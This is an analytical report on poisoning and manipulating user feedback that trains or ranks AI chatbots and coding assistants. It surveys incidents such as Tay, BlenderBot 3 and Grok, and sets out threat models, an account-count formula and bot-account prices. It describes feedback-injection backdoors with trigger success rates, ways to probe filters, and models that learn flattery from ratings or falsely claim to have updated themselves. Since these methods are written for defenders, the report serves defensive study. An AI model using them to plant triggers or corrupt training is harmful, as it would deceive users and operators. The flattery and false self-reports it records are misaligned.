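# Manipulation of live user feedback to AI systems: poisoned ratings, coordinated campaigns and defences

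## How user ratings change a model, and where they can be corrupted

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants record their users' reactions. A user might press a thumbs-up, pick the better of two answers, correct a line of generated code, or give up and leave. Engineers use these records to train the next version of the model, compare candidate versions and decide which to release. A feedback channel is any route by which such reactions reach a system that trains, ranks or selects models. Almost anyone can open an account and try to corrupt the result by rating answers, whether for fun, for a cause, to hurt a competitor or to win a bet.

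User ratings are worth collecting even though a company could rely on paid annotators instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. There is also evidence that users notice problems automated judges miss. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared answers that models had revised with and without the user's feedback. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem in question significantly more often, yet language models acting as judges frequently preferred the worse version. A company that used an AI judge to throw out unfair complaints would therefore probably throw out good ones as well.

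Explicit feedback is a user's deliberate rating of an answer, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating or a vote between two answers. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the company infers a judgment, such as rephrasing the question, accepting a code suggestion or coming back the next day.

### From a click to a released model

Meta's pipeline is a useful example because Han and colleagues published many of its numbers. A user of the Meta AI chatbot presses and holds an answer and picks a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues class this as implicit feedback, but it is explicit by the usual definition. The reaction becomes a training example made up of the answer, the prompt, up to ten turns of conversation and the label 1. An answer without a heart gets the label 0 and so counts as a negative, although most users who don't react presumably mean nothing by it.

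The next step, sampling, changes how much influence each click has. Users put a heart on roughly 0.1% of messages. Meta's team built a training set of one million examples in which hearts made up 10%, a hundred times their natural share. Oversampling is a sensible way to teach a model about a rare event, but it increases the influence of fake hearts as much as real ones.

Meta did little filtering at this stage. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a proper one, so training on the raw data discourages a model from refusing. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, saw little improvement and decided against heavy filtering. They knowingly left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score later. Other systems' filters may check for quality more than for honesty. *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024), a study of attacks on coding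 assistants, reports that Pangu-Coder and CodeFuse discard code with syntax errors, and that Jigsaw ignores feedback when the user has heavily changed the model's output. A small malicious edit with valid syntax passes both checks.

Other companies collect different kinds of preference data. Some applications show two answers side by side and ask which is better. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some of these applications train on the choices, while others use the choices only to compare models. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures at once and trains on the user's selection. Researchers also extract preference data from ordinary chat logs in which nobody clicked anything. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes two resources built this way. WildFeedback turns logs into pairs of better and worse answers, and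 WildFB turns them into graded satisfaction labels.

Meta used its million examples to train a reward model, a model that scores answers, to predict the probability that an answer would receive a heart. The chatbot under training then drafted four answers to each prompt, and Meta used the highest-scoring draft to update it. The overall score also included a helpfulness score and a safety score, both learned from expert annotators, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version of the chatbot and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

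Engineers compare candidate models before a release, and Meta used the heart-trained reward model for this too. Across ten earlier models, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate at which real users gave hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using it, alongside other checks, to block weak candidates. Meta then ran a live A/B test, in which random groups of users got different versions, and the aggressive version drew 28% more hearts than the baseline. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar process for ChatGPT, with several weighted reward signals, offline tests, trials by expert staff and a small A/B test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An additional reward signal based on such ratings probably helped make GPT-4o so flattering in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew the update within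 days.

The ratings affect both training and evaluation. False ratings can therefore help train a worse model and then help it pass evaluation, through either the A/B test or a reward model trained on the same ratings.

### What training does with a rating

Suppose the records are comparisons, each saying that answer A beat answer B. Reward models for this kind of data usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other:

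P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 0.85 above B, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.85), which is about 1/1.43, or 70%. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it.

Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from votes. If A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B, training adjusts the scores until the predicted win rate is also 70%, which happens at a gap of about 0.85. If someone then adds 20 false votes for B, A has won 70 of 120, or 58%, and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.34. At the original scores, each false vote also changes the scores more than an honest vote for A does, because the size of the adjustment equals the probability the model had given to the outcome that did not happen. That probability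 is 0.70 for a vote against A and 0.30 for a vote for A. Honest votes for B have the same larger effect. Because a real reward model scores text, a vote on one pair also shifts the scores of similar answers.

Users give a heart or a thumb to a single answer, without comparing it with another, so Meta trained its reward model to predict a yes or a no directly. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI did the same with its thumbs ratings.

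Two common methods train the chatbot directly on the ratings, without a reward model. Both use a frozen copy of the chatbot as a reference, and an answer's "score" is the logarithm of the ratio between the chatbot's probability of writing it and the copy's. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives both formulas. DPO, or direct preference optimization, takes a pair of answers and puts their scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that training widens the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimization, needs only one answer and one reaction. A like makes the answer more probable, while a dislike makes it less probable without providing a better one. KTO also corrects for how far the chatbot has drifted from the copy overall.

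### Where an outsider can act

As Hillel and colleagues describe, an ordinary user chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the answer. Choosing the prompt gives the user considerable power, because they can word a question so that the answer they want is likely to come up, wait for it and then like it. Companies have taken comfort from the fact that users can't write the answers themselves, and from the belief that many honest users will dilute the effect of any dishonest one.

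An edit box gives users more control than a rating does, because a user who corrects a coding assistant's suggestion writes the text that the system will learn from. Sun and colleagues list seven parts of coding assistants that developers or researchers have improved with user feedback, including the model, the filters before and after it, and the ranker that orders its suggestions. Two of the seven can pass on a correction without any training. One retrieves earlier users' corrected code as examples for new prompts, and the other stores answers for reuse. A malicious correction in either could reach another user long before the next model is released.

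An attacker can also submit more ratings by controlling many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who creates bot accounts, consents to data sharing on each and uses scripts to submit ratings. A cap on ratings per account does little against one person with five hundred accounts.

The effect of false ratings depends partly on which topics they target, because users don't rate all topics equally. At Meta, hearts cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing. A thousand false ratings spread over everyday conversation would be diluted by many honest ones, but the same thousand on a minor politician, an obscure software library or a small language might be most of the evidence the model gets on that topic. A company that knows only the overall share of bad ratings in its data therefore doesn't know how exposed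 it is.

### Attacks, campaigns and honest ratings that mislead

People use "manipulation" loosely for several things that call for different responses.

| Kind | Who rates, and how | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback poisoning | Someone gives false or selected ratings to make the trained system behave in a chosen way | The model learns the attacker's lesson |
| Brigading | Many real people rate in concert, usually after a public call | The crowd outweighs everyone who did not hear the call |
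| Vote rigging | People vote on a leaderboard to move a chosen model | The ranking is wrong, even if no model changes |
| Trolling | Individuals rate perversely for amusement, with no settled aim | The data gets noisier, and sometimes a prank sticks |
| Honest but unrepresentative feedback | Sincere users rate, but they differ from those who stay silent | The model suits the raters and fails the rest |
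| Learning to please | Sincere users rate, and training finds what wins their approval | Ratings rise while the answers get no better |

These categories overlap, since members of a brigade may sincerely believe in their votes and a poisoner may organise a brigade. The problems in the last two rows can arise without anyone trying to manipulate the model. Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up in a chat window; thumbs-down is easier to understand, since people click it in frustration. Users of Meta's chatbot often end a conversation warmly with a heart, and when Han and colleagues optimised too hard for the heart score, the chatbot began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In live feedback, the same person normally writes the prompt and judges the answer. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert also quotes, suspects that this leads to flattery.

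Honest raters can also be wrong about the facts. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge, a separate model, had accepted. One test used simulated customers who could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. This happened because a rating cannot include information the rater lacks, a limit that should also apply to ChatGPT. The 80% figure itself should not be carried over, because the models were tiny by commercial standards (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) and no real customers took part.

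The hardest case to classify is a story that GPT stopped responding in Croatian because Croatian users had downvoted too many of its answers. *Lost in Translation*, a blog post from the translation company Ciklopea, repeats it as "a popular story from the AI community". The post gives no source, so it is safer to treat the case as hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible enough to examine.

Suppose people who write in English like 80% of the answers they rate, and people who write in Croatian like only 40%, because the Croatian answers are worse. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers can learn that Croatian text tends to earn a dislike. If the chatbot sometimes replies to a Croatian question in English, the reward model may score that reply higher, and further training will make the switch more common. KTO could have the same effect by repeatedly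 pushing down Croatian answers. Opinions that could do real harm as single ratings would be useful if the company collected them as comparisons between two Croatian answers. Any penalty for Croatian would then apply to both answers and drop out of the score difference, so the votes could only teach the model which answer is better.

Nobody in this example attacked the model, so a search for dishonest raters would find none, and deleting the downvotes would discard feedback from the people with the best grounds for complaint. But a group that wanted to stop the model from answering in Croatian could leave much the same records, with real accounts giving a thumbs down to answers to Croatian prompts. A single rating doesn't reveal the rater's intent, and even ten thousand may not. The operator can at least check the outcome without knowing the cause, by asking each candidate model questions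 in Croatian and checking which language it answers in.

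## What people have tried against live chatbots

### Trolls

The best-known case of users spoiling a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft took it down. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" but did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common suspicion that people had used Tay's "repeat after me" function, and that Tay both repeated the phrases and learned them. Some of the offensive tweets were repetitions and others were Tay's own, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Tay is a weak precedent for feedback poisoning because the attackers used conversation rather than ratings, and a bot that repeats whatever people tell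 it can be offensive without any retraining.

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to American adults in August 2022, had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Within days it was repeating antisemitic stereotypes and casting doubt on whether Joe Biden was president (Hearing, *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, 2022). Trolls may have goaded it into some of these replies, but their ratings couldn't have trained it to produce them. The technical report *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the launch version had learned from paid crowdworkers' feedback, and that Meta would use the public's ratings to train later versions. The offensive replies were also rare. Users had flagged 0.11% of messages as inappropriate, according to Meta AI's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

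Meta's later analysis of how hostile users rate messages is more useful. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, studied about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a cut-off they admit is fairly arbitrary. They estimated that about 30% of users were hostile in this sense. They then asked crowdworkers whether the bot's messages were good, with three judging each message, and compared the verdicts with the users' own reactions.

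| User's reaction to the bot's message | Judged good, standard conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

The messages hostile users liked were somewhat better than the ones they ignored, and the messages they disliked were much worse. If these users had mostly rated perversely, the liked messages would have been worse than the ignored ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations was genuine, even when the conversation was abusive. Hostile users liked 1.5% of the bot's messages, compared with 2.6% in standard conversations.

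This evidence has a gap because the classifier sorted people by what they wrote, not by how they rated. Someone who chatted politely while giving false ratings would count as a standard user. Xu and colleagues tried to remove such people by dropping users whose ratings clashed too often with a model's predictions, but the reward model's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. This suggests that false ratings did limited damage, or that the filter missed many of them. Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, found that trolls tend to be repeat offenders, a pattern that could help a filter identify them.

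In the best-documented case of hostile users rating a live chatbot, the retrained model was better than the original. Evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%, although Meta had also trained it on crowdworkers' labels and safety data.

### Musk's request for "divisive facts"

In June 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, told a user that the American right had committed more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail". Within three days he had promised an update that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", as Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*. He planned to have a new version of Grok add missing information and delete errors, and then to retrain on the result.

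On June 21 Musk also asked the public for training material. Neowin's *Musk disables Grok's text generation after 'anti-woke' chatbot praises Hitler* (2025) reproduces the post: "Please reply to this post with divisive facts for @Grok training." He said these should be "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) lists claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Others denied the Holocaust, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

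The request invited anyone to supply training text, which gives a contributor more control than a thumbs-up does. The owner of the system chose the slant and asked for help with it, so this was not an attack by outsiders. xAI does not appear to have said whether it used any of the replies, and its representative did not immediately answer Axios' request for comment.

On July 8, seventeen days after Musk's call for facts, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Changes to Grok's instructions explain the episode better than Musk's call, to which Neowin traces it. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every question, to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed a software update that was live for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific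 behavior'*, the update brought back old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. JNS reported in *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic violent content* that, according to the company, the update had made Grok mirror extremist content from users and the underlying model was not the cause. If so, users influenced Grok's replies through the posts it was reading at the time, not through training.

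Tests by the New York Times also suggest that the instructions shifted Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without these prompts gave much more neutral answers. If xAI had trained the model heavily on the crowd's "facts", that version should have shifted too. The test can't rule out a small effect on particular topics, or that xAI used the replies in a later model.

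xAI may still collect corrections from users in other ways. During the July episode Grok's account thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping xAI to identify problems and update the model, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The post did not explain how those complaints reach training, or whether anyone checks who is making them.

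### Campaigns by users

Activists have also tried to change a chatbot without its owner's invitation. In August 2025, Pomerantz asked readers of the Jewish newspaper *The Algemeiner* to argue with chatbots about Israel, in an article titled *How You Can Help Train Major AI Platforms to Tell the Truth*. The article includes a long conversation in which leading questions gradually brought ChatGPT to agree that claims of genocide and starvation in Gaza are more likely to be untrue than true. Partway through, after ChatGPT conceded that data from Hamas needed independent checking, Pomerantz asked it to adjust its approach for everyone. ChatGPT replied that it had updated its approach "to future answers, for you and for others".

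That reply is not evidence of any change. A chatbot can't retrain itself in the middle of a conversation, and Pomerantz did not report asking the same questions from a different account. According to the article, which cites unnamed AI experts, one person's effort probably won't last, but many people's conversations will "definitely" affect answers to the general public. The second claim is too confident, though it could be true. Some researchers extract preference data from ordinary chat logs, and a company that did the same might interpret these conversations as a user correcting the chatbot and then being satisfied. Pomerantz didn't mention the rating buttons, which are the more direct route. The Washington Times (2025) ran an opinion piece that December with a similar premise, that users shape these models by questioning and challenging them.

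There seems to be no well-documented campaign from 2025 or 2026 to downvote a chatbot's answers or report them en masse. People who organised against OpenAI in those years used other kinds of pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained so loudly that its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to restore the old model for paying subscribers. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Altman as adding that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Usage then became a feedback channel for choosing models, and everybody knew its purpose. Fans of GPT-4o could have kept it running by having conversations they didn't need, though there is no evidence that they did.

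The QuitGPT campaign of 2026 asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel their subscriptions and tell others, in protest at OpenAI's closeness to the Trump administration. It claimed more than 700,000 supporters, according to Futurism. If enough people with similar politics left, the remaining raters would be less representative. A company looking for suspicious accounts would find nothing wrong, because a boycott doesn't falsify any ratings.

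### Influence through web pages

People who want to change what chatbots tell the public have had more visible success by publishing web pages than by manipulating user feedback. The clearest example is the Ballot Brief, a site with profiles of American election candidates. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology executive, built it with AI agents and intended chatbots to be part of its audience. Duncan and Schaul (2026) tested its reach for the Washington Post in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*. They asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide to an address in each of about 3,100 counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%.

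Some of the site's mistakes spread. It credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. Ezrick says he aims for accuracy, and he changed how the site works after hearing the reporters' findings. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, worries about political slant because Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video service popular on the right. The errors that Duncan and Schaul describe, though, look more like carelessness than bias.

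The chatbots searched the web when someone asked a question, found the page and used it in the answer, so no rating was involved. A page like this can affect answers as soon as a search tool finds it, while a false rating has no effect until the next round of training. The chatbot also cites the page, so outsiders can count how often the method works. The effect is easier to reverse, too. After the reporters told OpenAI about their results, ChatGPT's citation rate fell to 4% in about a week, whereas removing the influence of bad ratings from a trained model would usually mean retraining it or returning to an earlier version. But the problem can reappear in other chatbots. Claude had mostly used established voter guides in the first round of tests, but began linking to the Ballot Brief often in the second.

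Governments pay for this kind of influence too. In September 2025 Israel hired Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's 2020 campaign manager, as Axios reported in *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), from the Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, quotes his initial agreement as promising "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), puts the contract at $46.5 million and describes hundreds of articles across several websites. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data. The Quincy Institute cites disinformation experts who reviewed the news outlet Drop Site's analysis of chatbot queries and training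 data and believe the campaign is working. Articles like these can reach a chatbot through search or the web text used in its initial training, but neither route depends on user feedback.

### Why confirmed cases are scarce

None of these is a confirmed case of outsiders corrupting a live chatbot's preference training. Ratings can change a released model, and they probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, but there is no sign that those raters were acting in bad faith.

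Perhaps hardly anyone has tried. When Meta checked old ratings of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 against independent judges, it found roughly what that would predict, with little deliberate lying even from hostile users. It would also make sense that campaigners prefer other methods, since a publisher can watch the citations arrive, whereas someone pressing thumbs-down can't tell whether it made any difference. But BlenderBot 3 was a research demo, and few people stood to gain from corrupting it. If a lack of reward has kept attackers away, they should appear first where success pays directly. There are already claims that bettors rigged votes for profit on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

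Successful filtering is a less convincing explanation. If filters were stopping many attacks, companies would have records of blocked campaigns, and models trained on unfiltered ratings would be clearly worse. Filtering improved BlenderBot's reward model by only 1.3 percentage points. Meta filtered its later heart data only lightly, and users still gave the resulting chatbot more hearts. Other companies may attract more attacks and filter harder, but they have published too little to tell.

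Companies might also know about attacks and keep quiet. If so, we would expect cases to emerge years later through lawsuits or former employees, and companies to explain themselves mainly after failures the public had already noticed. The explanations so far fit that pattern. Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI all explained their failures after public embarrassments, and Microsoft still withheld the details of the attack on Tay. A company that caught a ratings campaign before release would have much less reason to mention it.

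Finally, attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing. If so, outsiders should come across unexplained oddities on narrow topics by accident, and better methods should uncover groups of linked accounts in old logs. The BlenderBot data suggest that a false flag would be hard to tell from an ordinary difference of opinion, at least when judged on its own. Even in standard conversations, crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with 44% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate.

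The scarcity of public cases probably means that few trolls or activists have seriously tried to retrain a major chatbot with ratings. They usually want an audience, so they would probably have boasted if they had succeeded. A business sabotaging a competitor would stay silent, so we can't tell from the public record whether such attacks never happened or went undetected. An operator can learn more about its own product by repeating Meta's check, which needed crowdworkers to re-judge fewer than 10,000 rated messages, and comparing the results account by account.

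## Describing the attacker and estimating the cost of an attack

Operators have no confirmed case to learn from, so they have to work out in advance which attacks to defend against. Security teams do this by writing a threat model, a short description of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, classifies feedback poisoning under LLM04, the entry for data and model poisoning in a widely used risk list from the security nonprofit OWASP. That category doesn't distinguish an attack using five fake accounts from one using five thousand, so a useful threat model has to be more specific.

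| Entry | Question to answer | Example: a firm promoting its software library |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What should the system do after the attack? | Recommend the firm's library to people who use a rival one |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know about how the company uses feedback? | Release dates and the privacy policy, but not the filters |
| Access | Which parts of a feedback record can the attacker control? | The prompt and the edited code |
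| Budget | How many accounts and ratings, and how much money and time? | 200 accounts for two months |
| Secrecy | What happens if somebody notices? | The operator deletes the data and customers find out |

Most attackers want to make a model worse, promote something, slant its answers on a topic or plant a hidden trigger. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. The goal affects the cost, because honest ratings dilute a broad attack more than a narrow one, and few honest users will ever rate answers to one obscure phrase. An attacker planting a hidden trigger also needs more secrecy than a troll, who wants people to notice.

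Attackers can fill gaps in their knowledge by experimenting. Sun and colleagues describe how an attacker could discover a coding assistant's filters. The attacker submits batches of harmless, distinctive feedback that differ in one respect, such as the length of the edit, and checks after the next update which batches had an effect. On one test system, this showed that the filters accepted edits of 25 characters but rejected edits of 50. Keeping the filter rules secret may therefore protect a company for only one update.

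### What the attacker controls

Access makes the biggest difference to what an attack can do. The attacker has more access in each row of this table than in the row above.

| The attacker controls | Typical position | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The rating only | A voter judging answers to someone else's prompts | Misreporting which of the model's answers is better |
| The prompt and the rating | An ordinary chatbot user | Steering the model towards an answer, then rewarding it |
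| An edited answer | A programmer correcting suggested code | Writing the text that the system learns from |
| The stored dataset | An insider, or a hacker who has broken in | Writing the prompt, the answer and the rating |

Hillel and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically let the attacker write both the question and the answer. Their results are therefore a rough upper limit on what an ordinary user, who controls only the prompt and the rating, could achieve. Such a user needs the model to give the desired answer some of the time but not always, because rewarding an answer that the model already gives every time teaches it almost nothing.

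### An early test on coding assistants

In 2024, Sun and colleagues studied attacks in which users edit answers, and called them feedback data injection. They listed seven components and suggested what an attacker might do for each.

| Component | What it learns from | What poisoned feedback might do |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter, which rejects unwanted requests | Prompts and acceptances | Let abusive requests through |
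| Example retriever, which adds earlier solutions to a prompt | Prompts and edited code | Pass hidden instructions to the model |
| Cache, which reuses earlier answers | Prompts and edited code | Give another user a malicious answer |
| The model | Prompts and edited code | Plant a hidden trigger |
| Output filter, which blocks insecure code | Prompts, suggestions and acceptances | Let chosen insecure code through |
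| Ranker, which orders suggestions | Suggestions and acceptances | Put chosen code first |
| Code fixer, which repairs errors | Suggestions and edited code | Turn a repair into sabotage |

Removing the edit box would protect only four of the seven components. The other three, the two filters and the ranker, learn from whether people accept a suggestion, so a user who can't edit anything could still influence them.

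Sun and colleagues then attacked two systems they had built themselves, because they considered it unethical to experiment on commercial ones. One was a copy, running on GPT-3.5, of Jigsaw, a research tool that writes code for the Python data library pandas. For each new request, Jigsaw finds the four most similar earlier requests in its store and shows their solutions to the model. The researchers added a short comment containing an instruction or a message to 94 answers and submitted them as corrections, and the filters accepted 88. The system then retrieved at least one malicious example for 176 or 218 of 340 test requests, depending on the search method. But the model produced what the attacker wanted for only 0.6% to 8.8% of the requests.

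The low success rate partly reflects how the two types of comment worked. Comments that gave the model an order worked best when only one of the four examples contained one, and almost never worked when more did. Comments that the model was supposed to imitate were nearly useless alone but succeeded about 95% of the time when all four examples contained them, and no test request retrieved more than three poisoned examples. Jigsaw also rejects examples whose requests are too similar to stored ones, which makes it harder to flood the store with copies.

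The other target was a code-completion system that retrained its model on each new batch of corrections. Sun and colleagues tested CodeGen, a model with 350 million parameters, and used public Python code in place of real users' feedback. They planted three hidden triggers, which made the model suggest an obsolete security protocol, an advertisement or a malicious library with a misspelled name. Nine malicious samples in a batch of 85,082 made the triggers work in 20.5% to 68.6% of attempts. With ten times as many, each worked about 94% of the time.

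The effect faded as the model trained on clean data. After four clean batches, the triggers planted at the lowest rate had stopped working, but those planted at a rate of 1% still worked in 31% to 96% of attempts. Poisoning another batch restored the triggers, so an attacker who can't carry out a large first attack may have to keep repeating small ones.

Sun and colleagues tested three published detectors on batches in which 1% of the samples were malicious, and all three did badly. Activation clustering groups samples by the model's internal representation of them. For one trigger, it removed 43.7% of the malicious samples and 45.1% of the clean ones, which is about as good as deleting samples at random. Spectral signatures, which searches those representations for outliers, removed few clean samples but never caught more than 3.2% of the malicious ones. ONION, which looks for words that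 are improbable in their context, at best flagged 55% of the malicious material along with 46% of the harmless material.

Both models are old, and CodeGen was small even for its time, so the success rates are a poor guide to current products. The acceptance of 88 out of 94 samples is more relevant because it depended on the filters, not the model.

### How many accounts an attack needs

Sun and colleagues estimated that about ten malicious accounts could plant a trigger in a system where 100,000 users share their data. This assumes that the attacker needs 0.01% of the samples and that a malicious account submits as much feedback as an honest one. On that reasoning, a system with ten times as many users would take ten times as many accounts to attack. But Hillel and colleagues cite newer evidence that the absolute number of malicious examples matters more than their share. It is therefore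 safer for an operator to start from a number:

accounts needed = K / (s × f × r)

K is the number of poisoned ratings the attacker needs in the training data, and r is the number of ratings each account submits. The company samples a share s of all ratings for training, and a share f of the sampled poisoned ratings passes its filters.

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 100, s is 0.05, f is 0.5 and r is 20. The company samples one of each account's 20 ratings on average, and that rating has a 50% chance of passing the filters. Each account therefore contributes half a poisoned rating on average, so the attacker needs 200 accounts. The next table changes one input at a time.

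| Change to the example | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| The attacker needs 1,000 poisoned ratings | 2,000 |
| The company trains on every rating (s = 1) | 10 |
| The company samples 1% of ratings | 1,000 |
| Filters pass 94%, as Jigsaw's did | 107 |
| Filters pass 5% | 2,000 |
| Each account submits 5 ratings | 800 |
| Each account submits 100 ratings | 40 |

An attacker with 200 accounts would reach 100 ratings on average, but would fall short almost half the time. About 235 accounts would give a 95% chance of reaching 100 ratings, if the company samples and filters each rating independently. A filter that removes whole groups of linked accounts would make the outcome much less predictable.

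The inputs also affect each other. Submitting more ratings per account reduces the number of accounts needed, but an account that submits 100 ratings may attract attention. If that attention lowered the survival rate from 50% to 5%, the attacker would need 400 accounts instead of 40.

Sampling is a weaker defence than it appears in the table. If the effect of poison depends on its share of the data, taking a random 5% of all ratings doesn't help, because it removes honest and false ratings in equal proportion. The sampling rate may also be much higher for some ratings than for others. Meta's training set contained a hundred times the natural share of hearts, so an operator in that position should calculate s for hearts alone. K is the hardest input to estimate. On a leaderboard, K is instead the number of votes the attacker needs to change a rank.

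### What accounts cost

Many sites try to keep out fake users by texting a code to each new user's phone, but vendors sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in Science led by Anton Dek and Jon Roozenbeek, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of these verifications for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Dek and colleagues attribute the high Japanese price to SIM costs and photo ID rules. Vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

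When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Platforms now block many virtual numbers, but a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's. An attacker who paid 26 cents for every attempt, including failures, would spend $1.24 per working account at the lower success rate and no more than 29 cents at the higher one.

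An attacker may not need a phone number to use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* explains that opening an account doesn't generally require one. OpenAI does require one for a user's first API key, which gives software access to its models, and it doesn't accept internet-based numbers.

Accounts that look more trustworthy cost more. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling "high trust" Google advertising accounts for £5 to £300 each. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals can buy synthetic identities capable of passing formal identity checks for $200 and up. At these prices, the 200 accounts in the example would cost between £1,000 and £60,000, and 200 synthetic identities would cost at least $40,000.

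| What the company requires | Price per account | Price of 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| A text-message code, average US price | $0.26 | $52 |
| A text-message code, average Japanese price | $4.93 | $986 |
| A $100 yearly subscription, as Sun and colleagues quote for GitHub Copilot | $100 | $20,000 |
| An identity check, using synthetic identities | From $200 | From $40,000 |

These figures leave out labour and the cost of disguising where the accounts connect from. But they may overstate the subscription cost, since an attacker could resell paid accounts afterwards, as Sun and colleagues note.

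Some businesses already run fake accounts on a far larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its chatbot Claude. It says they wanted to copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers, and doesn't accuse them of manipulating ratings. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Moonshot, one of the three, used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 per account. Automation therefore allows far more than 20 ratings per account, so a limit that low would have to come from the operator's rules or the attacker's caution.

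### AI agents as raters

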